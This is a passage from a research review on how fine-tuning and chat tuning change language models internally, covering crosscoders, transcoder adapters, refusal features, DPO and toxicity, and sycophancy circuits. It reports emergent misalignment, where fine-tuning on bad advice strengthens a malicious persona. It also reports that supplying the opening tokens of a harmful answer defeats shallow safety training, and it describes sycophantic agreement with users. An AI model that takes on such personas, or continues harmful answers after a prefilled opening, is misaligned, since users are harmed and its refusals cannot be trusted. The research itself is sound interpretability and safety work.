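Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because this makes the training answers more probable, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour. Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, even though the model received only a score that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a set of example answers, so this result fits the idea that training strengthens a character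 the model already has.

This supports the selection account, but a serious limitation is that the dictionary predates the fine-tuning, so the method was likely to find only old features. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show that activating an old feature is enough to cause much of the behaviour, although they don't rule out that new features also contribute.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, so that features that only reflect the field would cancel out. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time.

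In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single persona feature raised the misalignment rate of a good-advice model to 62%. This case was exceptional, as only about a fifth of the selected features produced misalignment. But randomly chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect, so the result doesn't come from steering in general.

Training on harmful advice also weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on harmful medical advice, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

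They then searched a million web documents for texts that activate the persona features, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into answers to prompts. Fine-tuning on 1,000 AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did, at a rate of up to 10.8%. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. They acknowledge that the question-and-answer form or the AI-written style might explain the difference, and that crosscoders might reveal new features that their method can't detect.

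Chat tuning could strengthen a helpful character from pretraining through the same mechanism, but these experiments don't test that. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward because the misbehaviour was already known, was easy to bring out and came from brief, narrow training. They suggest that analysing the effects of longer training might require tools such as crosscoders.

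### Modelling the changed computation

Training a model to reason changes it more broadly than planting a fact or a trigger, but researchers still know roughly what to expect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on 800,000 examples produced by the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It writes much longer solutions than the original model and often interrupts them with "Wait". *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies this pair by modelling the changed computation instead of the activations.

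They focused on the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately. A transcoder adapter is a sparse set of features that runs alongside the base model's MLP and supplies what fine-tuning changed:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + b + \sum_j \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + c_j)\, d_j$$

Here $e_j$ determines which inputs activate feature $j$, and $d_j$ is the direction it adds to the output. The attention layers and all other parts come from the reasoning model and stay fixed. Training adjusts the adapter until the combined model matches the reasoning model's internal states and next-token probabilities. It also penalizes mismatches when the first layers of one model feed into the remaining layers of the other. This penalty keeps later adapters from correcting the errors of earlier ones.

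Unlike a crosscoder, the result is a working model, so Hu and colleagues could run it and compare its predictions with the reasoning model's:

| Model | Tokens on which its top prediction differs from the reasoning model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with an adapter averaging 0.1 active features per layer and token | 13.6% |
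| The same, with an adapter averaging 10 active features | 9.2% |
| The same, with fully retrained MLPs instead of an adapter | 8.5% |

The adapters also matched the reasoning model's response lengths and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its accuracy gains on mathematics and science tests. Without an adapter, the hybrid in the second row showed little sign of reasoning, so the changes to attention are not enough to produce reasoning on their own.

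An AI judge sorted a sample of 7,000 features from one adapter by the texts that activate them. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% concerned reasoning itself. Hu and colleagues suggest that more of the training's effect may come from knowledge of these technical subjects than from new ways of reasoning. However, the number of features in a group is only a rough guide to its importance, because a small group of features can have a large effect on behaviour.

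On one competition problem, for example, the combined model correctly worked out that the answer was 70, then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction through the adapter and found mainly two groups of features. One group makes hesitation words more likely, and the other is active on template tokens in the prompt. They found no features for checking the answer or representing doubt about it.

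The two groups together contain 5,623 features, or 2.4% of the adapter. Removing them reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and cut the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of difficult competition problems. Adding both groups to the hybrid model made it hesitate often, while adding either group alone had much less effect. Suppressing the features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy.

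Apart from the template features, the hesitation features took their input mainly from the base model's own processing of the text. Hu and colleagues see this as support for earlier findings that reasoning training reuses existing representations. The result fits the selection account, although the adapter's features are new computation by design, even when they respond to representations the base model already had.

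The study covers one pair of fairly small models, and the tuned one was trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The adapters also don't explain the changes to attention. That could be a larger gap for chat tuning, because attention carries information from the turn markers to the tokens of the answer.

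## The features that chat tuning adds in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues have made the most detailed study so far of the features that chat tuning adds. Using a BatchTopK crosscoder, the version that avoids most features wrongly classed as exclusive to one model, they found 134 chat-only features in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and described 15 of them individually. For each of the 15, they read texts from five ranges of activation strength, guessed what the feature responds to, and wrote new prompts to check the guess.

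### What activates the features

| What the feature responds to | Example activations | Share on template tokens | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about personal experience, especially the model's own | 57.1 on "When were you scared?", 15.7 on "When are people scared?" | 28% | 0.43 |
| False statements by the user | | 16% | 0.33 |
| False statements, with more activity on template tokens | | 48% | 0.22 |
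| Requests that leave out needed information | | 25% | 0.38 |
| Questions the model lacks the information to answer | 52.4 on "What is the current Gold price?", 0 on "What determines the current Gold price?" | 39% | 0.25 |
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 on a question about building a bomb, 0 on three other sensitive prompts | 27% | 0.22 |
| Stereotypes | 53.5 on "Why are men so evil?", 0 on the bomb question | 32% | 0.25 |
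| Harmful content in the user's message | from 0 to 77.2 on the same four prompts | 54% | 0.18 |
| Sensitive topics in general | from 42.2 to 64.9 on the same four prompts | 48% | 0.15 |
| A refusal the model has just given | 44.8 after it declined to insult Swiss people | 97% | 0.06 |
| Requested length | highest on a request for a paragraph | 40% | 0.26 |
| Requests for detail | 82.2 for a detailed cake recipe, 0 for a one-sentence recipe | 93% | 0.08 |
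| Requests for a summary | 100.6 for "summarize", 16.7 for "critique" with the same passage | 50% | 0.20 |
| Requests to rewrite something | | 59% | 0.14 |
| Jokes, just after they end | | 68% | 0.28 |

The paper's summary table swaps the descriptions of the stereotype and harmful-content features, so the descriptions in this table follow the example prompts instead. A low reconstruction ratio means the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model contains little that resembles the feature.

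Several of the test prompts differ by only a word or two, which rules out simple explanations. The two questions about gold both contain "current Gold price", but only one asks for a fact that changes daily, so the feature that separates them can't be responding to the topic. The feature for detail varies by degree, with a value of 80.6 for a "lengthy" recipe and 19.9 for a "super short" one.

Five features in this list relate to refusal. Four respond to the user's message, each to different reasons for refusing, with some overlap. The fifth activates after a refusal. It was also active, with an activation of 29.1, when the preceding reply refused to say where Paris is, so it seems to track refusals whether or not they were justified.

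The researchers chose these 15 because they were easy to interpret, so the other 119 may be less clear than the list suggests. Some of the themes also appear in the team's L1 crosscoder, which was trained on the same two models. It has a feature for requests beyond the model's knowledge and one for questions about Gemma itself, and both passed the checks for chat-specific features.

Of the 134 features, 40% have more than half of their activity on template tokens, although these tokens make up only a small part of most conversations. A natural explanation is that the markers after the user's message are a convenient place to store a summary of it. At the marker that opens the model's turn, the whole request is available and the answer has not started.

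Across the 15 features, the last two columns have a rank correlation of about −0.74, so the features that depend most on template tokens tend to have the weakest counterparts in the base model. The features for false statements and personal questions, which the chat model mostly detects from the user's words, have some of the strongest counterparts. This pattern makes a low ratio a less reliable sign of a new concept. The base model never learned to use the turn markers, so almost any information the chat model stores there will look new, even if the base model represents it at other positions.

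### Steering towards a refusal

To check whether the refusal features affect what the model writes, Minder and colleagues steered the chat model on the prompt "How do I make cheese?" At every position $i$ of the prompt, they added the feature's direction to the middle-layer activation:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $m_j$ is the highest activation they had observed for feature $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They did not modify the answer positions.

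With the harmful-instructions feature at $\alpha = 1$, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned the necessary knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, it warned that stereotypes are harmful and that people should not be reduced to them. In both cases it then discussed cheese-making. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model can partly correct for steering as it writes.

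The two directions produced different justifications for refusing, so they contain more than a general signal to refuse. However, the stereotype feature worked best at $\alpha = 5$, five times its highest natural activation. An effect at that strength shows that the later layers can respond to the direction this way, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in normal use.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the features carry

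A feature can be easy to interpret and still have little to do with how the two models differ in practice. Minder and colleagues therefore tested how far the features can turn the base model's internal state into the chat model's. For a set $S$ of features, they built the hybrid activation

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

and let the remaining layers of the chat model finish the computation. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the intact chat model. With no features added, the late chat layers simply receive the base model's activations, and this gives the full gap. If adding a set of features halves the divergence, it has closed 50% of the gap.

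The test used 512 conversations, with answers written by the chat model. The researchers reported results for whole answers and separately for tokens 2 to 10. They left out the first token because one comparison restores the chat model's own states at template positions, which would make the prediction of that token correct almost automatically.

Using the whole dictionary closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over the early tokens. In this version, the hybrid is the base activation plus the difference between the crosscoder's two reconstructions, so shared features that differ in strength or direction also contribute.

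Next they took the 3,176 features whose directions were most one-sided towards the chat model and split them in half. On the early tokens, the more one-sided half closed 50% of the gap and the other half 6%. This is good evidence that the relative norm identifies features that matter for behaviour, at least in a BatchTopK crosscoder. However, only 134 of the 1,588 features in the more one-sided half meet the cut-off for being chat-only, so the 50% should not be credited to the chat-only features in the table.

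Using the chat model's states at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else reduced the divergence as much as adding the better half of the features, or slightly more. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 on the early tokens. Changing a handful of positions in each conversation therefore has about as much effect as adding more than a thousand features at every position, though neither eliminates the divergence completely.

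The most worrying result for the method came when the researchers repeated the test with the reconstruction error, the part of the difference between the models that no feature in the dictionary explains. Over full answers, adding the error closed slightly more of the gap than adding the reconstruction. On the early tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction. The dictionary seems to capture how the chat model opens an answer much better than how it continues one.

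The reconstruction and the error are complementary parts of the difference, but each can close about 60% of the same gap because KL divergence isn't additive. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the remaining distance. If each part supplied half of the difference, in the same direction, adding either one would leave about a quarter of the divergence and so close 75% of the gap. The percentages are useful for comparing methods, but they needn't sum to 100%.

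### Why the first tokens differ most

In these conversations, the average divergence on tokens 2 to 10 was more than three times the average over the full answer. Minder and colleagues present this as confirmation of an earlier finding about safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions on 330 harmful requests. They gave both versions of a model the same harmful answer and measured, at each position $k$,

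$$D\left(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right)$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it much as their base models would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

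Conversely, forcing base models to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so much of what chat tuning had to add was the tendency to start one.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train these models. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores only answers the model itself produces, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning that training could correct. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that recover from a harmful start, the divergence at later positions increased.

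With newer training methods, the divergence can extend well beyond the early tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains reasoning models to think through the safety of a request, and reports that they diverge strongly from the starting model throughout the answer on safety data but very little on general data. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model that first assesses the user's intent also stays far from its base model from the first token onwards. This second result is partly due to format, since the base model starts answering at once while the trained one starts with an assessment. Both results still suggest that the concentration on early tokens comes from particular training recipes rather than from chat tuning in general.

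A change that shows up mainly in the first tokens of an answer could come from any layer of the network. In the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the chat model's late layers performed worst on these tokens when they received the base model's middle-layer states. Much of the computation that determines how an answer begins must therefore happen in the first half of the network.

### Features trained on the difference

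*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a later research post by part of the crosscoder study's team, tests an autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations. It reports that the autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and its error closed 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed about 60%.

The difference autoencoder has an advantage in this test because it trains on the same quantity that the test adds to the base model. The size of the improvement is still informative. An autoencoder trained only on the chat model explained more of the variance in its own target (91% against 82%), but its chat-specific features closed much less of the gap. The researchers suspect that some of the difference between the two models' activations is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the difference autoencoder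 leaves this noise out.

They also used latent scaling to pick out the features most specific to the chat model. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, such features from the difference autoencoder closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, while those from the crosscoder and the chat model's autoencoder closed 10% to 20%. The difference autoencoder has many more features below these thresholds, so they trained a version with only 2,304 features in total. This smaller version still closed 37% and 55% of the gap at the two thresholds, and 82% with all its features.

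In the same post, the researchers applied a base-model autoencoder to Gemma's chat model and looked for features that had become more active, but they could not interpret the results. They list several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, a weak autoencoder, and a difference between the base and chat models that is too large for the method. This failure matters for the studies of emergent misalignment, which also relied on an autoencoder from before fine-tuning.

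Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on Activation Differences*, independently trained a difference autoencoder with about 18,000 features on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They used it to explain individual words. Their method first finds a token where the base and chat models' predictions diverge strongly, and then calculates for each feature direction $v$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda}\, D\left(p_{\text{base}+\lambda v}\,\|\,p_{\text{chat}}\right)$$

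which is how fast the divergence changes as a little of $v$ enters the base model's activation. The feature with the most negative value brings the base model closest to the chat model for a small push. Since a small push may not predict the effect of a large one, the researchers check the result by steering.

In one of their examples, the chat model refuses an inappropriate prompt that involves translating a phrase. At one point in its answer, the chat model writes "you" where the base model would write a quotation mark with a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase in 92% of samples when it continued from the quotation mark, and in 71% when it continued from "you". Steering the base model with the selected feature raised its probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved its divergence from the chat model at that token.

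Aranguri and colleagues also found a feature that seems mainly to suppress a phrase. They built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that, and had it continue a friendly greeting that offered help "with any questions". The next words were "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the feature reduced this to 2% and made continuations such as "you have" common. Lists of features usually describe what each one adds, so a reader could easily miss one that suppresses something.

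Another feature influenced role-play. Subtracting it stopped the chat model from playing an assigned character, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request it otherwise refused. A feature for uncertainty made the model hedge even on questions with a definite answer. Aranguri and colleagues did this work in a two-week research sprint and call the findings preliminary. They think base and chat models differ in too many ways for the method to work at its best, and they recommend comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

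### A half-converted model that names ChatGPT

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* also describes a simple experiment in which the researchers replaced whole layers of the base Gemma 2 2B with those of the chat model, a few at a time, and talked to the hybrid at each stage. With half the layers replaced, it followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt style.

When the prompt was "Who trained you?", the hybrids from the early stages output "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The output correctly identified the model as Gemma, trained by Google, only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25, out of 26. The researchers attribute this to the chat model's layers representing something like "I am a chatbot", which the base model's remaining layers turn into the name that most often appears with chatbots in the pretraining text.

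If this is right, the general idea of being a chatbot and the name of the particular chatbot depend on different parts of the network. The base model's late layers would already be able to use the general idea, as the selection account predicts. The name is closer to the work of an output filter, because a change near the end of the network corrects it. However, the experiment appears only in a footnote, which gives no counts and covers no other questions, and hybrid models can behave in ways that neither original model would.

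### Filter, selection or new concepts

The results from Gemma 2 2B are evidence against the idea that chat tuning only adds an output filter. Most of the features in the table are halfway through the network and respond to the request, at the latest by the marker that opens the model's turn. An output filter would not require features that act this early. The chat model's late layers also lose much of their normal behaviour when they receive the base model's activations, and adding the missing features restores a good part of it.

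The refusal features can fairly be described as a filter that checks requests instead of answers. This fits with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. But it means that the model decides whether to refuse when it interprets the question, contrary to the output-filter account.

It is much harder to distinguish selection from reorganized concepts. A base model has to predict text in which people make false claims, tell jokes and ask for summaries, so it can probably represent at least some of these. Chat tuning may have copied this information to the turn markers, where later layers can use it to plan a reply. Such a copy would appear as chat-only in the crosscoder, as would a feature that tuning created.

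The personal-question feature is the most interesting candidate for a reorganized concept, because it responds most strongly to questions about the model itself. However, its reconstruction ratio is the highest in the table, which is evidence against reorganization. A more direct test would be to look for a direction in the base model that separates "you" questions from "people" questions in ordinary interviews, and check whether that direction matches the chat model's.

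These findings come from one layer of one model with about 2 billion parameters. The researchers repeated their checks for false features on two Llama models, but did not publish a comparable catalogue or causal test for those models. They also had to replace several template tokens with ordinary symbols in the Llama comparisons, because the base and chat models represent the original tokens so differently. The finding that template tokens are important in Gemma therefore still needs a clean replication.

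Results may differ between model families. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six preference-training methods to Llama, Qwen and SmolLM models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The same method could change features differently in different families. In Llama and Qwen, for instance, DPO made it harder to distinguish preferred from rejected answers using the models' activations, which the paper links to rotated shared features. The models were already chat-tuned, so the study covers only an extra round of training, with small adapters on the attention weights.

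## Fine-tuning as a small addition to existing mechanisms

A feature that looks new in a chat model may only redirect something the base model already computes. To check this, researchers need a task whose computation they can trace, such as counting letters or remembering which box an object is in. The claim that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper around existing mechanisms comes largely from such experiments, which began in 2023 with models far smaller than chatbots.

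### Counting letters with a known mechanism

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues worked with models whose abilities they had chosen. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained others from scratch on strings of letters generated by a grammar. In the main experiment, a model first learns to count how often letters such as *a* occur in a string, and is then fine-tuned to count only *b*.

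The researchers put a shortcut into some of the fine-tuning data. In these strings there is always exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model can get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one:

$$\text{answer}(x) = g(f(x)), \qquad f(x) = \text{number of } a\text{'s}, \qquad g(n) = n + 1$$

$f$ is the old capability and $g$ is the wrapper. For the string *abacbb*, the wrapped model counts two *a*'s and outputs 3, which is the correct number of *b*'s. It also outputs 3 for *aacb*, which contains only one *b*.

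Models fine-tuned on data with the shortcut often stopped giving correct answers when asked to count *a*, but they still represented the count internally. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and reduced accuracy on the new task, as expected if those neurons were the wrapper. Linear probes could usually still read the number of *a*'s from the intermediate layers. The Tracr models, whose attention patterns are easy to read, still attended to the *a*'s.

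Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the old task. Models that had seen many *b* questions in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had seen very few took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model pretrained to count *b*. The pruning test found wrappers in the models that had seen very few *b* questions, so this modest gap makes retraining weaker evidence for the wrapper than pruning is.

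A second set of experiments used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The fairest comparison is between a control model that had never seen twists and two fine-tuned models, all of which wrote twists in 12% of stories before this last stage. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share was 56% and 44% for the fine-tuned models and 31% for the control. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from very few stories. The training loss is stronger evidence that the fine-tuned models learned twists faster, since their loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control models never reached.

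### When fine-tuning built something new

Jain and colleagues conclude that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities", but their results include exceptions. When only 0.1% of the counting questions in pretraining were about *b*, the model still learned to count *b* properly, provided that fine-tuning used the higher of the two learning rates they tried and included some examples where the shortcut failed. With more *b* questions in pretraining, models learned to count *b* more readily, even when the shortcut worked in most fine-tuning examples. Accuracy still started low, so Jain and colleagues infer that the models acquired the ability during fine-tuning.

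The probe and attention results changed under similar conditions. Probes recovered the old count less well in models that had little exposure to *b* and were fine-tuned at the higher learning rate. In the Tracr models, attention moved away from the *a*'s only when the learning rate was high and the shortcut was absent.

A wrapper formed where an old computation plus a small correction was enough to fit the training data. The researchers had created this condition by adding the shortcut, and nobody knows how often chat tuning creates similar conditions. Jain and colleagues argue that pretraining on web text is so broad that a language model will usually have at least some ability relevant to a new task. This is plausible for summarizing text or declining a request, but less clear for difficult mathematics, where the post-trained SmolLM3 did much better than anything Vergara-Browne and colleagues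 could get from its base model.

The wrappers in these toy models were thin, and Jain and colleagues often found them in the second half of the network. This location would be consistent with an output filter, but the next experiments, which used preference training, showed a different arrangement.

### Toxicity after preference training

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a base model with about 355 million parameters. After training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

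They looked for the cause in the model's MLPs. An MLP's output is a sum with one term for each neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \text{GELU}(k_i \cdot x)$$

The vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. For some neurons, $v_i$ makes swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one such vector from the last layer's activations reduced the original model's toxicity to 0.305, so these vectors affect what the model writes.

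DPO barely changed the model's weights. Every set of weights, including both vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons were less active because their input had shifted by an offset $\delta$. For example, if $k_i \cdot x$ was 0.5 before tuning and $k_i \cdot \delta$ is −0.7, the new value is −0.2 and the neuron is almost inactive.

The offset comes from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons are inactive on a given prompt, so under GELU $m_i$ is slightly negative. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had moved their output vectors opposite to $\delta$, and multiplying by a negative activation turns this into a contribution along $\delta$. If $m_i$ is −0.1 and the vector moves by −0.02 along $\delta$, the neuron adds 0.002 to the offset. Thousands of such contributions can push the residual stream out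 of the region that activates the toxic neurons.

Lee and colleagues were also able to return the tuned model to about its original toxicity, further evidence that the capability had survived.

This addition is small, but unlike the wrappers Jain and colleagues describe, it is spread through the layers. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the difference comes from DPO's implicit penalty on moving the model's output probabilities far from those of the original.

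### How much the toxic neurons explain

Later that year, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer base models. They asked how much of DPO's effect comes from quieter toxic neurons. To find out, they took the 256 neurons whose outputs were most aligned with toxicity and set their activations in the original model to the averages from the tuned model:

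| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons | Share from all neurons that write less toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the drop in toxicity, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons write less toxicity and the others write more, which leaves a small net reduction. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that write less toxicity into four groups, by whether a neuron's output points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before tuning. Activations fall in toxic neurons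 and rise in neurons that point away from toxicity.

The shares in the last column are less impressive than they look because the four groups include every neuron that moved in the right direction, which is more than half of the network, and exclude every neuron that moved in the wrong direction. This selection is also why the share can exceed 100%. The result is good evidence that the effect is widely distributed, but it doesn't narrow down the mechanism much.

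Yang and colleagues reproduced most of DPO's effect by setting each neuron to a single average value, the same for every prompt and token, so DPO had mostly added a constant push away from toxicity. Even a 1% shift in the activations of 55% of the neurons, made directly in the original models, lowered toxicity to DPO's level or below in all four, with a small loss in another measure of text quality.

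A constant shift resembles the traces that Minder, Slocum and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning, and these DPO experiments are similarly narrow. They train a base model to avoid one kind of language when continuing encyclopedia sentences, not to act as an assistant. A constant shift cannot make a model refuse one request and fulfil the next, as a chat model must.

In the newer models, as Lee and colleagues reported, DPO barely changes the toxic neurons and works through many small shifts. Their claim that it works mainly by silencing those neurons does not hold in these models.

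### Keeping track of boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies an ability that fine-tuning improves. A prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q ...") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should continue with "apple". The base model, Llama 7B from 2023, did so in 66% of cases.

They traced the answer through the attention heads, the units within a layer that each fetch information from selected earlier tokens. A circuit of 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy when they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Some heads in the circuit find the right box's position in the list and pass it on. The final group of heads uses this position to fetch the object's name.

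The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B and averaged out the rest:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | conversations with a chatbot | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic, with a low-rank adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic, all weights trained | 82% | 72% |

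Randomly chosen circuits of the same size had almost no accuracy. The heads also had the same roles in every model. To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the arithmetic models into Llama 7B as both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the final group of heads alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. The base model's remaining layers could therefore use these outputs without adjustment.

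However, the 72 heads do not account for all the improvement. When the researchers searched for the circuit from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads did the same jobs as the originals, so fine-tuning had strengthened the mechanism partly by adding more heads to it.

Prakash and colleagues' title describes the arithmetic models better than the chat model. Vicuna, the only one of the three trained to be an assistant, gained just one percentage point in accuracy. Its results show that chat tuning preserved the circuit, but there was hardly any enhancement to explain. Vicuna was also trained only to imitate conversations, so the experiment did not test preference training.

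### Agreeing with the user

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of sycophancy that people often blame on chat tuning. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In this case, a model correctly answers a multiple-choice science question but switches to B when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)".

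The researchers needed to separate the heads that carry the user's opinion from those that fetch any answer. They therefore added a control prompt with no opinion, in which two options swap letters. The correct letter changes in this version, so heads that fetch answers should affect both prompts, while heads that carry an opinion should matter only when the prompt contains one. For each head, they took its output on the plain question and inserted it into the run with the opinion, then calculated

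$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the user's answer. An effect of 1 means that the patch completely undoes the influence of the opinion.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion starts to reach the last token of the prompt at about layer 12, and the model starts retrieving an answer at layer 17. A few early heads carry most of the opinion. On questions where the model always agreed with the user, patching the four strongest heads reduced the share of sycophantic answers to 13.5%. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. These heads seem to pass on a reference to the user's choice, which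 the later heads then look up.

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base model:

| | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between base and chat effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
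| Average effect of the ten strongest, chat model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The late heads are almost identical in the two models. The early heads also exist in the base model, but their effects are larger after tuning. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training barely changes answer retrieval and amplifies the components that carry a stated opinion.

The size of this amplification is uncertain. The early heads in the last two rows were chosen because they are the ten strongest in the chat model, which favours a high average for that model. The slope, which uses all the early heads, implies a smaller increase, of about a third. Each head's effect is also measured as a share of the opinion's total influence, so it can increase even if that total has not grown. The comparison covers one pair of models, and the chat model received its questions in a chat template while the base model received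 plain text.

### The same pattern in other circuits

Other comparisons also find that tuning changes the strength of existing circuits. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) studies prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in pretraining. In three model families, the same late attention heads determine whether the model follows the prompt or the remembered fact before and after instruction tuning, but tuning changes their weighting. When the prompt contained a brief false statement, reliance on the prompt ranged from 0.65 to 0.87 in the base models and from 0.22 to 0.37 in the chat models.

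Chat tuning made these models harder to mislead, which fits poorly with the idea that it simply teaches them to defer to whatever the prompt contains. Stated facts and user opinions may well influence a model through different attention heads, and tuning could strengthen one influence while weakening the other.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies neurons that become more influential when researchers disable others. In each of four model families, one example neuron already behaved this way in the base model, and tuning increased the effect in Qwen and Mistral. Such backup neurons also complicate pruning and similar tests, because the damage from removing a part can understate what that part normally does.

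The connections between components seem less stable than the components themselves, so a model can keep the same heads after fine-tuning and still be partly rewired. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a high or low number in a prompt pulls a later estimate toward it. The most important connections overlap substantially between base and chat models, but individual connections change rank. *Rewired or Gated?* also cites a 2025 study of arithmetic by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang group that studied persona features), in which fine-tuning kept the important components but shifted the connections between them.

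### Following a circuit through the training stages

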